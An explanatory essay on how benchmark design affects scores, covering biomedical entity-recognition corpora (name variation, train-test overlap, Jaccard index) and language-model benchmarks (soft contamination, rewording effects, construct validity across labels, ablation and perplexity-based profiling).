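Two corpora can cover the same diseases at the same density but name them differently. One may give each disease a single standard name, while the other uses abbreviations, synonyms and descriptions. A program with a good word list can do well on the first corpus but not on the second. Scores also depend on how many test names appear in the training documents, because a program can recognize a repeated name from memory.

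### Variation and ambiguity

Leaman and colleagues computed lexical variation (surface forms per concept) and ambiguity (concepts per surface form) for the six of their nine corpora that have concept identifiers.

| Corpus | Surface forms per concept | Concepts per surface form |
|---|---|---|
| CellLink | 3.74 | 1.07 |
| NCBI-Disease | 2.75 | 1.01 |
| BC5CDR | 2.47 | 1.02 |
| NLM-Chem | 2.42 | 1.02 |
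| CRAFT | 2.33 | 1.02 |
| BioID | 1.48 | 1.35 |

CellLink has the most names per concept because cell biologists assemble names from parts, as in "resting CD4 memory T cells". BioID has few names per concept, but its names are more often ambiguous, probably in part because several species share the same gene names. A program therefore has to recognize many wordings of the same concept in CellLink, while in BioID it more often has to use context to determine which concept a familiar name refers to.

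Names are spread very unevenly across concepts, which these averages don't show. Ferré and Langlais (2023), in *An analysis of entity normalization evaluation biases in specialized domains*, counted the names in the training and development parts of NCBI-Disease. The mean was 2.9 different names per concept and the maximum was 61, but the median was one, so at least half of the concepts show no variation. Variation also depends on how often a concept occurs, since a disease that annotators labelled once can have only one surface form in the corpus, however many synonyms doctors use.

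Average ambiguity can be misleading too. NCBI-Disease has only 1.01 concepts per name, but Ferré and Langlais found that 4.6% of its mentions have a name that annotators linked to different concepts in different places. The average counts each distinct name once, whereas the percentage counts every occurrence, so the ambiguous names are probably among the more frequent ones. In Bacteria Biotope, a corpus about where bacteria live, 19.3% of mentions have such a name. A program that uses only the name gives the same answer every time, so it must get some of these mentions wrong. Ferré and Langlais knew of no program for this task that used the context.

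### Kinds of variation

Ferré and Langlais illustrate the main kinds of variation with a concept called "tortoise":

- *Inflection:* "tortoises".
- *Synonymy:* "chelonian".
- *Hyponymy*, a name for a more specific thing: "Testudo graeca", a species of tortoise.
- *Nominal expansion*, extra words around the core name: "georgia populations of gopher tortoises".
- *Morphosyntactic variation*, a different arrangement of the words: "gopher tortoises populations in Georgia".

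A simple rule that removes word endings can match "tortoises" to "tortoise", but no spelling rule connects "chelonian" with "tortoise". In medical names, a single word may also correspond to several words in another form of the name. Leaman, Islamaj Doğan and Lu (2013), in *DNorm*, give the example of "oculocerebrorenal" and "eye, brain and kidney".

In a 2013 version of Bacteria Biotope, 60% of the mentions matched none of the names listed for their concept. On a later version, a program that reduced words to their base forms and then looked for an exact match linked 22.4% of habitat names correctly, while the best system linked 60.4%.

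Ferré and Langlais also ran two leading linking programs and a simple baseline of their own on two corpora. The table shows accuracy when the program is given the locations of the names.

| Program | NCBI-Disease | Bacteria Biotope |
|---|---|---|
| BioSyn | 89.6 | 59.1 |
| C-Norm | 73.8 | 64.8 |
| Simple baseline | 78.7 | 55.4 |

BioSyn scores 16 points higher than C-Norm on NCBI-Disease but six points lower on Bacteria Biotope. Some of this reversal comes from tuning. BioSyn corrects spelling mistakes and expands abbreviations before it links a name, and these steps add 8.3 points on NCBI-Disease but only 2.5 on Bacteria Biotope. C-Norm uses word representations that its developers had optimized on Bacteria Biotope. With standard representations, it scores 58.9 on that corpus, level with BioSyn. Ferré and Langlais also had to run C-Norm on NCBI-Disease with a smaller network than its developers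 recommend.

Scores also depend on the list of possible answers. The full vocabulary for NCBI-Disease has 9,664 concepts, of which only 751 occur in the corpus. When Ferré and Langlais removed the rest, C-Norm's accuracy rose from 73.8 to 86.3, while BioSyn's rose by only about one point. Some published evaluations on other corpora use similarly shortened lists, which make the task easier than it would be in practice.

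The two corpora also differ in how much their test sets repeat earlier examples. In NCBI-Disease, 63.3% of the test examples (a name together with its concept) also occur in the training or development documents, compared with 24.6% in Bacteria Biotope.

### Seen names, new names and new concepts

Kim and Kang (2022), in *How Do Your Biomedical Named Entity Recognition Models Generalize to Novel Entities?*, divided test mentions by what a program could have met in training:

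- *Seen names:* the training documents contain both the exact string and its concept.
- *New names for seen concepts:* the concept occurs in training, but under other names. A program may have met "ibuprofen", for instance, but not the brand name "Motrin".
- *New concepts:* neither the string nor the concept occurs in training.

They then measured how many names of each kind several programs found. The table shows recall on the diseases in BC5CDR. The word list marks every string that annotators had marked in the training documents.

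| Program | Seen names | New names, seen concepts | New concepts | All names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMedBERT | 93.1 | 78.3 | 75.7 | 87.3 |
| BioBERT | 93.3 | 74.9 | 73.7 | 86.3 |
| BERT | 91.5 | 64.0 | 63.4 | 81.4 |
| Word list | 96.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 61.4 |

The word list finds seen names better than any of the neural networks does. Its F1 over all names is 67.8, close to BioBERT's score on BC5CDR after training on the other disease corpus.

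BioBERT and BERT differ by only two points on seen names but by 10 or 11 on the rest. Biomedical training evidently helps most with unfamiliar names, so a corpus made up almost entirely of repeated names would hide most of that benefit.

Seen names make up about 63% of the disease mentions in the BC5CDR test set, new names for seen concepts 21% and new concepts 16%. (In Kim and Kang's table of these shares, the test and validation columns appear to be swapped. The "validation" column for NCBI-Disease adds up to 960 mentions, which is the size of the real test set, and the "validation" shares also reproduce the programs' overall recall more closely.)

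Overall recall is a weighted average of the three recalls, so it depends on this mix. With BioBERT's results and two invented mixes, it would be

0.70 × 93.3 + 0.15 × 74.9 + 0.15 × 73.7 = 87.6

0.20 × 93.3 + 0.40 × 74.9 + 0.40 × 73.7 = 78.1

The same program loses nearly ten points when names seen in training fall from 70% of the test to 20%. In one version of CADEC, a corpus of patients' forum posts about drugs, about 60% of the test mentions also occurred in training. Ferré and Langlais report that when other researchers built test sets with fewer repeats, scores fell by 15% on average.

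A corpus dominated by seen names can also discourage useful changes to a program. Kim and Kang examined 100 of BioBERT's errors on unfamiliar names and attributed 36 to the program relying too heavily on how annotators had labelled individual words in the training data. For example, "encephalopathy" always began a disease name in the training documents, so BioBERT missed "acute" in "acute encephalopathy". When they used a training method that weakens this reliance, recall improved on both kinds of unfamiliar name but fell on seen names, and overall performance fell too. A developer who looked only at overall performance would reject the method. However, the method also led BioBERT to mark some fragments, such as "Loss of", as diseases.

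Unfamiliar names cannot explain the whole loss between the two disease corpora. When BioBERT is trained and tested on NCBI-Disease, it finds 80.9% of the new names for seen concepts and 84.1% of the new concepts. If those rates held on other corpora, recall would stay above 80% even if every name in the test were new. But Kühnel and Fluck found that recall fell to 67.8% on BC5CDR. The rest of the loss must have other causes, such as different boundary rules and unfamiliar contexts.

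### One training name and COVID-19

A program's recall on the "new concepts" in a test set may be a poor guide to its recall on a disease that is new to medicine. Kim and Kang collected 5,000 PubMed sentences that contain the term "COVID-19", which occurs 5,237 times in them. They gave a program credit for any answer that included the term.

BioBERT found 45.7% of the occurrences after training on NCBI-Disease and only 3.4% after training on BC5CDR. The other neural networks did worse. Yet BioBERT's recall on new concepts was 84.1% on NCBI-Disease's own test set and 73.7% on BC5CDR's.

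The spelling of the name causes much of the difficulty. When Kim and Kang changed "COVID-19" to "COVID" in the test sentences and left the rest alone, recall rose to 85.8% and 55.1%. BioBERT missed "COVID-19" even where the context made its meaning clear, as in "treatment of COVID-19 patients with hypoxia".

NCBI-Disease contains the name "EA-2", short for episodic ataxia type 2, which has the same pattern of capital letters, hyphen and number as "COVID-19". Kim and Kang changed it to "EA" in the training documents and trained BioBERT again. Recall on COVID-19 fell from 45.7% to 11.2%, so this one name accounted for about three quarters of the original recall.

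BC5CDR has no disease names of the same form as "COVID-19", but it has many chemical names that are, such as "MK-486", so a program may learn that such strings are not diseases. NCBI-Disease also has several times as many abbreviations among its training names as BC5CDR. When Kim and Kang put ten invented names such as "IST-5" into the BC5CDR training documents, recall on COVID-19 rose from 3.4% to 27.6%. More training data did not help by itself. BioBERT's recall on COVID-19 was only 12.7% after training on MedMentions, which has several times as many disease mentions as either corpus.

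Nobody could have predicted these results from the F1 scores, which were 88.6 on NCBI-Disease and 84.3 on BC5CDR. Corpus size and the share of new concepts would not have revealed the difference either, because it depended on the form of a few names.

### Four levels of train-test overlap

Kim and Kang's method requires someone to sort every mention. Leaman and colleagues use a quicker measure, the *Jaccard index*, to compare the training and test portions as sets. The index is the number of items that occur in both sets divided by the number that occur in at least one. If the training set contains asthma, gout and measles and the test set contains gout and rabies, the index is 1/4. They compute it at four levels: all the words in the texts, the words inside labelled names, whole names, and concept identifiers.

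Comparing the levels shows what kind of novelty a test contains. In CellLink, the index is 27.9% for words inside names, 9.1% for whole names and 40.6% for concepts. Most names are new combinations of familiar words, and many refer to familiar concepts. For example, a program that has learned "CD4+ T cells" and "resting NK cells" has met most of the parts of "resting CD4 memory T cells". CellLink therefore mainly tests whether a program can interpret new wordings, and to a lesser extent whether it can handle unknown cell types, which is consistent with its high lexical variation.

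JNLPBA, a corpus of names for genes, proteins and cells, has an index of 35.9% for all words but less than 7% for whole names. Leaman and colleagues suggest this may partly explain why scores on JNLPBA have stayed relatively low, since a program gains little from memorizing names. The corpus has no concept identifiers, so we can't tell from the index whether the new names refer to new concepts.

### How 19.6% and 70% can describe the same overlap

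For NCBI-Disease, Leaman and colleagues report a concept overlap of 19.6% and infer that the corpus requires programs to handle "genuinely novel conceptual territory". Kühnel and Fluck report an overlap of 70% for the same corpus. The two figures differ because they are different measures of nearly the same thing.

The difference comes from the unequal size of the two portions. In the 2013 paper on the program DNorm, Leaman and colleagues count 670 concepts in the training portion and 203 in the test portion. If 70% of the test concepts also occur in training, the two portions share about 142 concepts. The number that occur in either is 670 + 203 − 142 = 731. The Jaccard index is then

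142 / 731 = 19.4%.

Even if every test concept occurred in training, the index would be only 203/670, or 30%, so 19.6% is about two thirds of the maximum for this corpus.

Neither paper makes this calculation, and Kühnel and Fluck do not say what their 70% is a share of. It must be a share of the test concepts, because 70% is above the highest Jaccard index possible here, and 70% of the training concepts would be more than twice as many as the whole test portion contains. Kühnel and Fluck's own counts are slightly different (632 and 192), but they also give an index of about 19%. Ferré and Langlais found that 27.3% of the test concepts were missing from the training and development portions combined, which gives a similar index of about 20%.

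NCBI-Disease mainly tests concepts that also occur in its training set. About 70% of its test concepts appear there. The new concepts tend to be mentioned less often, so they make up only about 17% of test mentions.

The choice of measure also changes how the two disease corpora compare. The next table uses counts from Kühnel and Fluck and, in the last row, from Kim and Kang.

| | NCBI-Disease | BC5CDR diseases |
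|---|---|---|
| Concepts in training | 632 | 649 |
| Concepts in test | 192 | 640 |
| Test concepts that occur in training | 70% | 60% |
| Jaccard index | about 19% | about 42% |
| Highest possible index | 30% | 99% |
| Test mentions of new concepts | 17% | 16% |

NCBI-Disease appears to have much less overlap between its training and test sets than BC5CDR when measured by the Jaccard index, but a larger share of its test concepts occur in training. The two corpora are almost equal when overlap is measured by mentions, which matters most for most scores because each mention counts once.

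The Jaccard index can also change when the test stays the same. If annotators added 300 concepts to the NCBI-Disease training portion, none of them in the test, the index would fall from 19% to about 14%, even though the training portion would still cover just as much of the test. The index is still useful for comparing levels within one corpus, as with CellLink, if the ratio of training size to test size is similar at each level. For comparing corpora, the share of test mentions whose name or concept appears in the training portion is more informative.

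### Reworded test questions in a language model's training text

The training text of most large language models is secret, so nobody outside the company can tell which test questions a model saw in training. Developers usually remove passages from that text that match test questions word for word. This filter can miss reworded copies, just as a search for exact names misses synonyms.

Olmo 3 is an exception because its developers publish the training data. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched all of Olmo 3's later training data, and a 1% sample of the much larger text from its first stage, for *semantic duplicates*. These are training items that pose the same problem as a test item in other words, or a more general problem that includes it. For each test item, a program picked out the most similar training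 passages, and a Gemini model judged up to 100 of them from each dataset.

Researchers found at least one semantic duplicate for every problem in MBPP, a set of basic Python exercises, and for 76% of the problems in a set from the programming contest site CodeForces. All the standard filters together caught only 10.9% of the duplicates for CodeForces and 0.6% of those for MBPP. They also found verbatim copies of about half the test puzzles in ZebraLogic, a benchmark Olmo's developers use to report results. The developers have since corrected the mistake.

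The figure for MBPP is less alarming than it seems. One of its exercises asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and any large collection of Python code will contain such functions. A model trained on them has learned a skill that programmers need. The MBPP score is then good evidence that the model can write common functions, but poor evidence that it can solve unfamiliar problems.

Spiesberger and colleagues next measured how much duplicates raise scores. They estimated from the MBPP results that about four in every 10,000 training examples duplicate any given test item. They then trained three small models on 10,000 examples, 500 of which were reworded versions of half the problems in MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories. The table shows how much higher these models scored than versions trained without the duplicates.

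| Model | Gain on the duplicated half (points) | Gain on the other half (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 16.9 | 11.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 13.2 | 9.9 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 15.3 | 11.4 |

The models improved almost as much on problems without duplicates in the training data. Removing every known duplicate from a test set would therefore not fully correct the score, because practice on similar problems from the same benchmark also raises it. Kim and Kang's categories do not capture this effect, since a MuSR problem may be new in wording and content and still follow a pattern the model has practised.

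Spiesberger and colleagues call such gains shallow when they do not extend to related benchmarks. Their evidence on whether the gains extend is mixed. The benchmark related to MuSR could hardly have revealed a modest improvement, because it was so hard that Olmo 3 scored 28%, barely above the 24% expected from guessing. In a separate experiment, reworded MBPP problems raised Olmo's score on HumanEval, another coding test, from 55.3% to 67.0%, which looks like a real gain in coding ability. On ZebraLogic, reworded puzzles helped little, and one version lowered the score.

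The MuSR experiment also shows only what duplicates could do. The search found no MuSR duplicates in Olmo's training data, so the experiment uses the duplicate rate from a different benchmark. About six of the 11 points Olmo gained on the other half came from the comparison model getting worse during training.

### Scores after rewording

When the training text is secret, researchers can reword the test questions and see whether the score falls. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Wording Effect* with 500 problems each from GSM8K, MMLU and MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems. One language model wrote about 20 new versions of each problem, and another checked that the correct answer had stayed the same. Eight open models with 7 to 34 billion parameters then answered them all.

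Phi-4, a Microsoft model, scored 93.4% on the original GSM8K problems. It answered the original and every rewording correctly for only 38.2% of the problems, and at least one version correctly for 99.2%. Across all models and benchmarks, the average gap between these worst-case and best-case scores was 74.7 points.

The worst case is a very strict measure, not an estimate of how a model would do on a reworded test. A model with an independent 95% chance of answering each version correctly would get all 20 versions right only 36% of the time. The results for single kinds of rewording are easier to interpret. Extra white space turned 11.7% of correct answers into wrong ones, and breaking a problem into a series of smaller questions did so for 48.9%. The first figure is surprisingly high for a change that adds no words, which suggests that some of the measured effect is general instability in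 the models' answers.

The higher figure may include faulty rewordings. In the paper's example, a problem about the thickness of four books becomes a list of questions, and Phi-4 replies that it lacks information. The printed excerpt shows none of the original measurements, so the reply may have been reasonable. Thakur and colleagues had other language models repeat the checks and got similar results, but no person verified that the rewordings kept the original meaning. The original scores also suggest a problem with the set-up for at least one model, since Qwen3-8B scores 48.0% on GSM8K while the older and slightly smaller Qwen2.5-7B scores 87.6%.

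Thakur and colleagues also report that strong models lose more from rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain more. Much of this difference arises because a model that already answers 95% of the problems correctly can gain at most five percentage points.

*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) compares models' original scores on each benchmark with their typical scores across 1,000 random selections of paraphrases, a less strict measure than the worst case. The order of the models stayed largely the same, but the results suggested that original scores may overstate what models can do. If leaked questions were the main reason, the overstatement should be greater on older benchmarks, whose questions have had more time to spread. The data lean that way, but the correlation (−0.33) is not statistically significant. A lower score after rewording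 is weak evidence that the original questions were in a model's training data, since a model that is only sensitive to wording would show the same drop.

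## Do language-model benchmarks with the same label test the same ability?

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They found that two "reasoning" benchmarks rank the models about as similarly as a "reasoning" benchmark and a "knowledge" benchmark do. Benchmarks with the same safety label, such as "bias", often rank the models quite differently. Many capability labels therefore seem to lack discriminant validity, and several safety labels seem to lack convergent validity.

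Such results are harder to trace to the corpus than those for the two disease corpora, which shared a task and a scoring rule. Language-model benchmarks usually differ in content, answer format and scoring all at once. In 1959, the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed separating these influences by measuring every construct with every method and comparing the correlations. For example, a researcher could write mathematics and history questions in both multiple-choice and open form. If scores on the two mathematics tests correlate more strongly than scores on the two multiple-choice tests, content matters more than format. Existing benchmarks do not cover every combination of content and format, so researchers have had to approximate this design.

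### Grouping the benchmarks by concept

Desai and colleagues first recorded the phrase each benchmark's makers used to describe its purpose, such as "mathematical reasoning" for GSM8K. They then gave benchmarks with similar purposes the same label. They kept the categories that *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* had already assigned and grouped the remaining benchmarks by their own judgment.

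The main analysis excludes eight benchmarks. On four of these, the best model barely beat the median one. On the other four, the ranking mostly reflected whether models followed the required answer format. The bAbI instruction asked for a single word, but 52 of the 1,000 questions needed two, and 47 models got all 52 wrong.

The table shows the 48 benchmarks that remained. Some come from the same dataset with a different task or scoring rule.

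| Label | Benchmarks | Pairs | What they include |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 8 | 28 | school mathematics, law-school logic questions, matching database records |
| Knowledge | 5 | 10 | MMLU, medical exams, common misconceptions |
| Comprehension | 2 | 1 | questions about stories, sorting texts into categories |
| Summarization | 2 | 1 | news articles |
| Refusal | 10 | 45 | declining harmful requests |
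| Bias | 8 | 28 | stereotypes, unequal treatment of groups |
| Over-refusal | 3 | 3 | wrongly declining harmless requests |
| Safety detection | 3 | 3 | recognizing harmful text |
| Unsafe behaviour | 3 | 3 | hazardous knowledge, flattering the user |
| Ethics | 2 | 1 | moral judgments |
| Privacy | 2 | 1 | leaking or misjudging personal information |

For four of the eleven labels, only one pair of benchmarks is available to measure agreement within the label. The "reasoning" label has many pairs, but its benchmarks cover very different material. In HellaSwag, a model must choose the most likely continuation of an everyday description, while in another benchmark it must decide whether two database records refer to the same thing.

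The open models range from half a billion to 685 billion parameters, and the closed models include Claude Sonnet 4.5 and o1. Each model answered at most 1,000 items per benchmark, without worked examples. None of these models is among the strongest of late 2026. But when Desai and colleagues compared models released before and after October 2024, eight of their nine main results held in both groups.

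### Which labels held together

Desai and colleagues measured agreement between benchmarks by ranking the models on each one and computing the Spearman correlation for every pair of benchmarks. Spearman correlation is the ordinary correlation applied to ranks, and it runs from −1 to 1. They compared the average correlation for pairs that share a label with the average for pairs that don't. Because related models tend to score alike, the researchers estimated the uncertainty by resampling whole model families.

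Capability benchmarks with the same label agreed fairly well, with an average correlation 0.29 higher than that of safety benchmarks with the same label. But capability benchmarks with different labels agreed just as well, and the difference between the same-label and different-label averages was zero to two decimal places. Desai and colleagues left summarization out of that comparison because it stood apart from the rest.

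The safety labels "refusal", "safety detection" and "bias" each included many benchmark pairs with correlations near or below zero. Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.42, because models that decline more harmful requests also tend to decline more harmless ones, which over-refusal benchmarks were designed to detect.

Two benchmarks can also rank models alike even if the models get different kinds of item wrong. Desai and colleagues therefore examined single answers on the 37 benchmarks whose items are simply right or wrong. They used *item response theory*, a method from educational testing that explains each answer by the ability of the test-taker and the difficulty of the item:

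probability of a correct answer = 1 / (1 + e<sup>−(*θ* − *b*)</sup>),

where *θ* is the model's ability and *b* is the item's difficulty. A model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance, and one whose ability is a unit higher has a 73% chance.

For each pair of benchmarks, the researchers hid a fifth of the models' answers and predicted whether each was correct, once using a single ability estimate per model for both benchmarks and once using a separate estimate for each. They scored the predictions by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer is rated more likely to be correct than a randomly chosen wrong one. If separate estimates predict no better than a shared one, the benchmarks may well measure the same ability.

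| Pair of benchmarks | Average gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Both knowledge | 0.002 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| One knowledge, one reasoning | 0.011 |
| Both reasoning | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| One refusal, one over-refusal | 0.062 |

By this test, the knowledge benchmarks are very similar to each other, but the reasoning benchmarks differ slightly more from each other than from the knowledge benchmarks. This fits the variety of material labelled "reasoning".

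The large figure for refusal and over-refusal needs some caution, because the two labels might still reflect one underlying tendency. In this model, a higher ability always raises the chance of success on both benchmarks, so the model cannot represent a single tendency to refuse that helps on one and hurts on the other.

Desai and colleagues also tested whether particular benchmarks fit another label better. BBQ's accuracy score, which developers often report as a measure of bias, correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. The average absolute correlation was 0.15 higher.

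### Why reasoning and knowledge may look alike

The overlap between reasoning and knowledge may come partly from the way Desai and colleagues ran the tests. They asked models for step-by-step working on only one of the eight reasoning benchmarks, GSM8K. On the other seven, they asked for just a letter, a yes or no, or a short final answer. Cobbe and colleagues found that a model lost three quarters of its GSM8K score when it had to answer without intermediate steps. Models that do no hidden reasoning before they answer therefore had little chance to show multi-step reasoning on most of these benchmarks.

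The study also does not correct for general ability, which raises a model's scores on nearly everything and so makes scores on benchmarks with different labels correlate. Desai and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest removing the shared component in future work.

Desai and colleagues state two other limits. Benchmark makers often describe their concepts so vaguely that weak agreement between benchmarks could mean either a bad test or two reasonable definitions. Some concepts also have several parts that need not correlate, which the researchers consider more likely for safety than for capabilities. They therefore do not treat low agreement among safety benchmarks as proof of poor construction.

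### Is it the content or the answer format?

To test the influence of format on benchmarks labelled reasoning, comprehension and refusal, Desai and colleagues predicted the correlation between each pair of benchmarks from whether the two share a label and whether they share a format. With three formats (multiple choice, free text checked against a fixed answer, and free text graded by another language model), the coefficient was 0.275 for format and 0.138 for label. When they used only two formats, graded by a language model or not, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the one for label fell to −0.058.

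This is weaker evidence for a format effect than it seems, because the benchmarks graded by a language model are almost the same set as the refusal benchmarks. A language model grades nine of the ten refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. The exception, SGBench-mcq, is a multiple-choice refusal test, and it clusters with other multiple-choice tests. But its task is also different, because the model chooses between two options instead of responding to a harmful request.

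The bias benchmarks allow a better comparison because several of them score race and gender separately. Race and gender scores from the same benchmark agreed far more closely than, for example, gender scores from two different benchmarks, with a difference of 0.72 between the average correlations. The design of a benchmark evidently matters more here than the group it concerns. However, the race and gender versions of a benchmark usually share question wording, topics, format and scoring, so the result doesn't show which part of the design is responsible.

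### Searching for items that test a stated skill

Labels are often too broad for somebody with a particular use in mind. Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026), in *BenchBrowser*, describe a search tool that finds relevant items among about 70,000 from more than 20 benchmark suites. It works in three steps:

1. The user describes a use, such as "understanding geopolitical tensions in Southeast Asia", and a language model writes three sample test questions for it.
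2. The tool converts the sample questions into numerical representations of their meaning and retrieves the benchmark items with the most similar representations.
3. A language model removes items that are clearly off the subject.

A language-model judge rated 89% of items in the top 20 results as at least partly relevant for broad topics and 84% for skills, but only 56% for concrete tasks, such as tips for winter gardening.

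The tool can show gaps in content without running any model on the items. Diddee and colleagues used it to search for variants of the same skill and counted only fully relevant results. For mathematical word problems, every result was relevant for finance, but only half were for inventory management. For stories, the share was 76% for fantasy and 52% for historical fiction, and programming languages differed even more. These figures are rough because a language model chose the variants and judged the results, but they describe the corpus's content more directly than correlations between scores do.

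Diddee and colleagues then asked whether different sets of items for the same skill rank models similarly. For skills that already have a dedicated test, they ranked eight models with 4 to 14 billion parameters, once on that test and once on the items the tool had retrieved. They kept only skills for which human judges had rated the retrieved items at least partly relevant on average.

Even a perfect set of retrieved items would not reproduce the ranking exactly, because a small sample is noisy. Diddee and colleagues therefore drew samples of the same size from the dedicated test and measured how well these reproduced its full ranking. Their measure of disagreement is

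divergence = *τ*<sub>sample</sub> − *τ*<sub>retrieved</sub>,

where each *τ* is an average Kendall's tau. The first compares samples from the dedicated test with the full test, and the second compares the retrieved items with samples from the dedicated test.

This comparison slightly exaggerates disagreement. *τ*<sub>retrieved</sub> compares two small samples, which are noisier than the full test, so it would tend to be lower even if the retrieved items were ideal. Diddee and colleagues also compared pairs of samples from the dedicated test, and for most skills these agreed nearly as well as a sample did with the full test. Noise therefore does not explain the largest divergences.

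Two sets of questions about the Hindu religion clearly fail to test the same ability. The dedicated test asks for facts, such as which god is associated with a flying elephant. The retrieved items came from HellaSwag, and one begins with advice on how to learn about ancient Hinduism. Some of the models that did best on the dedicated test were nearly the worst on the HellaSwag items.

Two items can share a topic and still test different abilities. The HellaSwag item seems to require a sense of how advice usually continues and little knowledge of Hinduism. Diddee and colleagues attribute the result to a change in format or scoring, but this explanation is less likely because both tests are multiple-choice and scored by accuracy.

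Other cases are harder to interpret because both the content and the scoring differ. Under the label "solving puzzles", one item asks how many objects on a desk are not gold, which has a single right answer. In another, a person wants help with a first crossword, and the score depends on whether a judge prefers the model's reply to a reference reply.

The rankings are also less reliable because the paper's appendix gives conflicting accounts of how the team chose its search phrases. In one account, the team used the phrase with the most relevant results for each skill. In the other, it chose a phrase separately for each model, using the one whose retrieved set gave that model its best score. If the second account is correct, the eight models answered different questions, and this alone could have changed their order.

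### Removing an ability from a model

Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Profiling*, tried to find out what a benchmark tests by damaging a model and measuring how much its score falls. They proceeded as follows:

1. They defined ten abilities based on research into human intelligence. These are analogical, commonsense, deductive, inductive, quantitative, spatial and temporal reasoning, recall of a given passage, long-term knowledge, and understanding of relationships.
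2. For each ability, they had OpenAI's o4-mini write 2,000 multiple-choice questions.
3. They estimated how much each weight, or parameter, matters for those questions. The estimate is the size of the weight multiplied by how fast the model's error changes when the weight changes.
4. They set the most important 1.024% of the weights in the model's MLP layers to zero. These layers process each position in the text separately, while attention layers combine information across positions.
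5. They ran the original and the damaged models on ten benchmarks and computed an *Ability Impact Score*:

Ability Impact Score = (original score − damaged score) / (original score − chance score).

Suppose a model scores 75% on a test with four options per question, where guessing gives 25%. If its score drops to 70% after the damage, the Ability Impact Score is 5/50, or 0.10. For tests with written answers, the chance score is zero.

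The method assumes that step 4 removes one ability and leaves the others mostly intact. The paper's results for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct cast doubt on this. The table shows what happened when Kim and colleagues removed "quantitative reasoning".

| Benchmark | Original score | Damaged score | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.3% | 74.2% | 4% |
| Natural Questions (open) | 17.9% | 13.6% | 24% |

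Removing quantitative reasoning lowered the score on Natural Questions by 4.3 points and the score on GSM8K by 3.1. It should have hurt GSM8K far more, because Natural Questions consists of factual questions that people typed into Google. The gap is wider in percentage terms because the original score on Natural Questions was low.

The paper's full table of Ability Impact Scores gives different values for the same two cases, 0.060 and 0.070 instead of 0.04 and 0.24. Kim and colleagues do not explain the discrepancy. Even with these values, quantitative reasoning matters less for GSM8K than for factual questions, and it ties for sixth place among the ten abilities that GSM8K supposedly needs. Long-term knowledge ranks first for GSM8K, and spatial reasoning ranks first for Natural Questions.

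The result more plausibly means that the removal is not specific to one ability than that GSM8K hardly tests quantitative reasoning. Ten human experts matched the diagnostic questions to the right ability 92.2% of the time, so the questions seem sound. But this doesn't show that the weights important for those questions serve only that ability. Some may help with reading any question. Setting the same number of randomly chosen weights to zero would show how much of each loss is general damage.

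The answer format also seems to affect the scores strongly. Averaged over the ten removals in the full table, the Ability Impact Score is between 0.01 and 0.05 for each of the six multiple-choice benchmarks, and between 0.07 and 0.19 for each of the four that require a written answer. Kim and colleagues conclude that the two programming benchmarks, which have the highest averages, require an especially broad set of skills. But a slightly damaged model may simply be better at picking an option than at writing a working program or an exact answer.

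Kim and colleagues repeated the analysis on two other models with about 7 billion parameters. They report an average similarity of 0.64 between the models' profiles, above a reference line of 0.5. That line is too low for a baseline, because by their formula two unrelated profiles of ten random, evenly spread values would have an average similarity of roughly 0.75. A similarity of 0.64 is therefore poor evidence that a profile reflects the benchmark and not just one model.

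### Comparing benchmarks by the text that predicts their scores

In *Mapping Overlaps in Benchmarks through Perplexity in the Wild*, Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) looked for a measure of overlap that does not depend on answer format. They used *perplexity*, which measures how poorly a model predicts a piece of text. For a single word, it is 1 divided by the probability the model gave that word, so a word with a probability of one quarter has a perplexity of 4. Low perplexity suggests that the model was trained on similar text.

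The researchers used 32 models, 89 benchmarks and about 8.45 billion word positions in RedPajama, a public collection of training text. For each benchmark, they looked for words on which the better-scoring models have lower perplexity, or consistently higher perplexity. They kept roughly the top 1% of these words and added them one at a time to a regression that predicts the benchmark scores, until another word no longer improved the prediction enough. The chosen words, with the text before them, form the benchmark's *signature*. Two benchmarks overlap if the models with relatively low perplexity on one signature also have relatively low perplexity on the other.

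Ordinary score correlations were high for almost every pair of benchmarks, and they depended on the benchmark's source. Scores on MMLU's history questions correlated more strongly with scores on its chemistry questions than with scores on another history benchmark. Correlations averaged around 0.8 among benchmarks from the same family or with the same format, significantly higher than among other pairs.

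The signatures showed an effect of subject but almost none of family or format. Overlap averaged 0.285 between benchmarks of the same type and 0.105 between types. Mathematics and logic had an overlap of 0.21. Logic and instruction following overlapped more than some benchmarks of the same type did, which suggests that a logic score may partly reflect whether a model follows the instructions.

Humanities benchmarks had less in common with one another than benchmarks from different categories did. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the range of countries and cultures the humanities benchmarks cover. If so, what a model needs to know for "history" depends on which countries are in the corpus, just as what it needs to know for "disease" depends on which conditions are.

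Wu and colleagues put each model's perplexities on a common scale before comparing signatures, which removes much of the difference between generally strong and generally weak models. This helps explain why signatures overlap less than scores do. Noise may be another reason, because random signatures would overlap very little, whatever the format of the benchmarks. With 8.45 billion candidate words and only 32 models, some words will match a benchmark's scores by luck. If the candidates were independent and none had a real connection with the scores, the best would still have a correlation of about 0.8.

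Noise cannot be the whole explanation, because it would not produce more overlap within a subject than between subjects. Wu and colleagues also report that their results hold up on models left out of the regression. But the regressions fit some benchmarks much better than others, explaining 93% of the variation between models on GSM8K and 45% on MMLU.

The words in a benchmark's signature often have little to do with the ability the benchmark is meant to test. Signatures of knowledge benchmarks tend to come from text about the same field, while those of logic benchmarks often contain numerals and connecting words. One explanation from Wu and colleagues is that a benchmark also tests reading, following instructions and handling the answer format, and that its signature reflects whichever of these separates the models most. If so, format can influence signatures. To test this directly, researchers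 could give the same models the same questions in two formats and compare the signatures.

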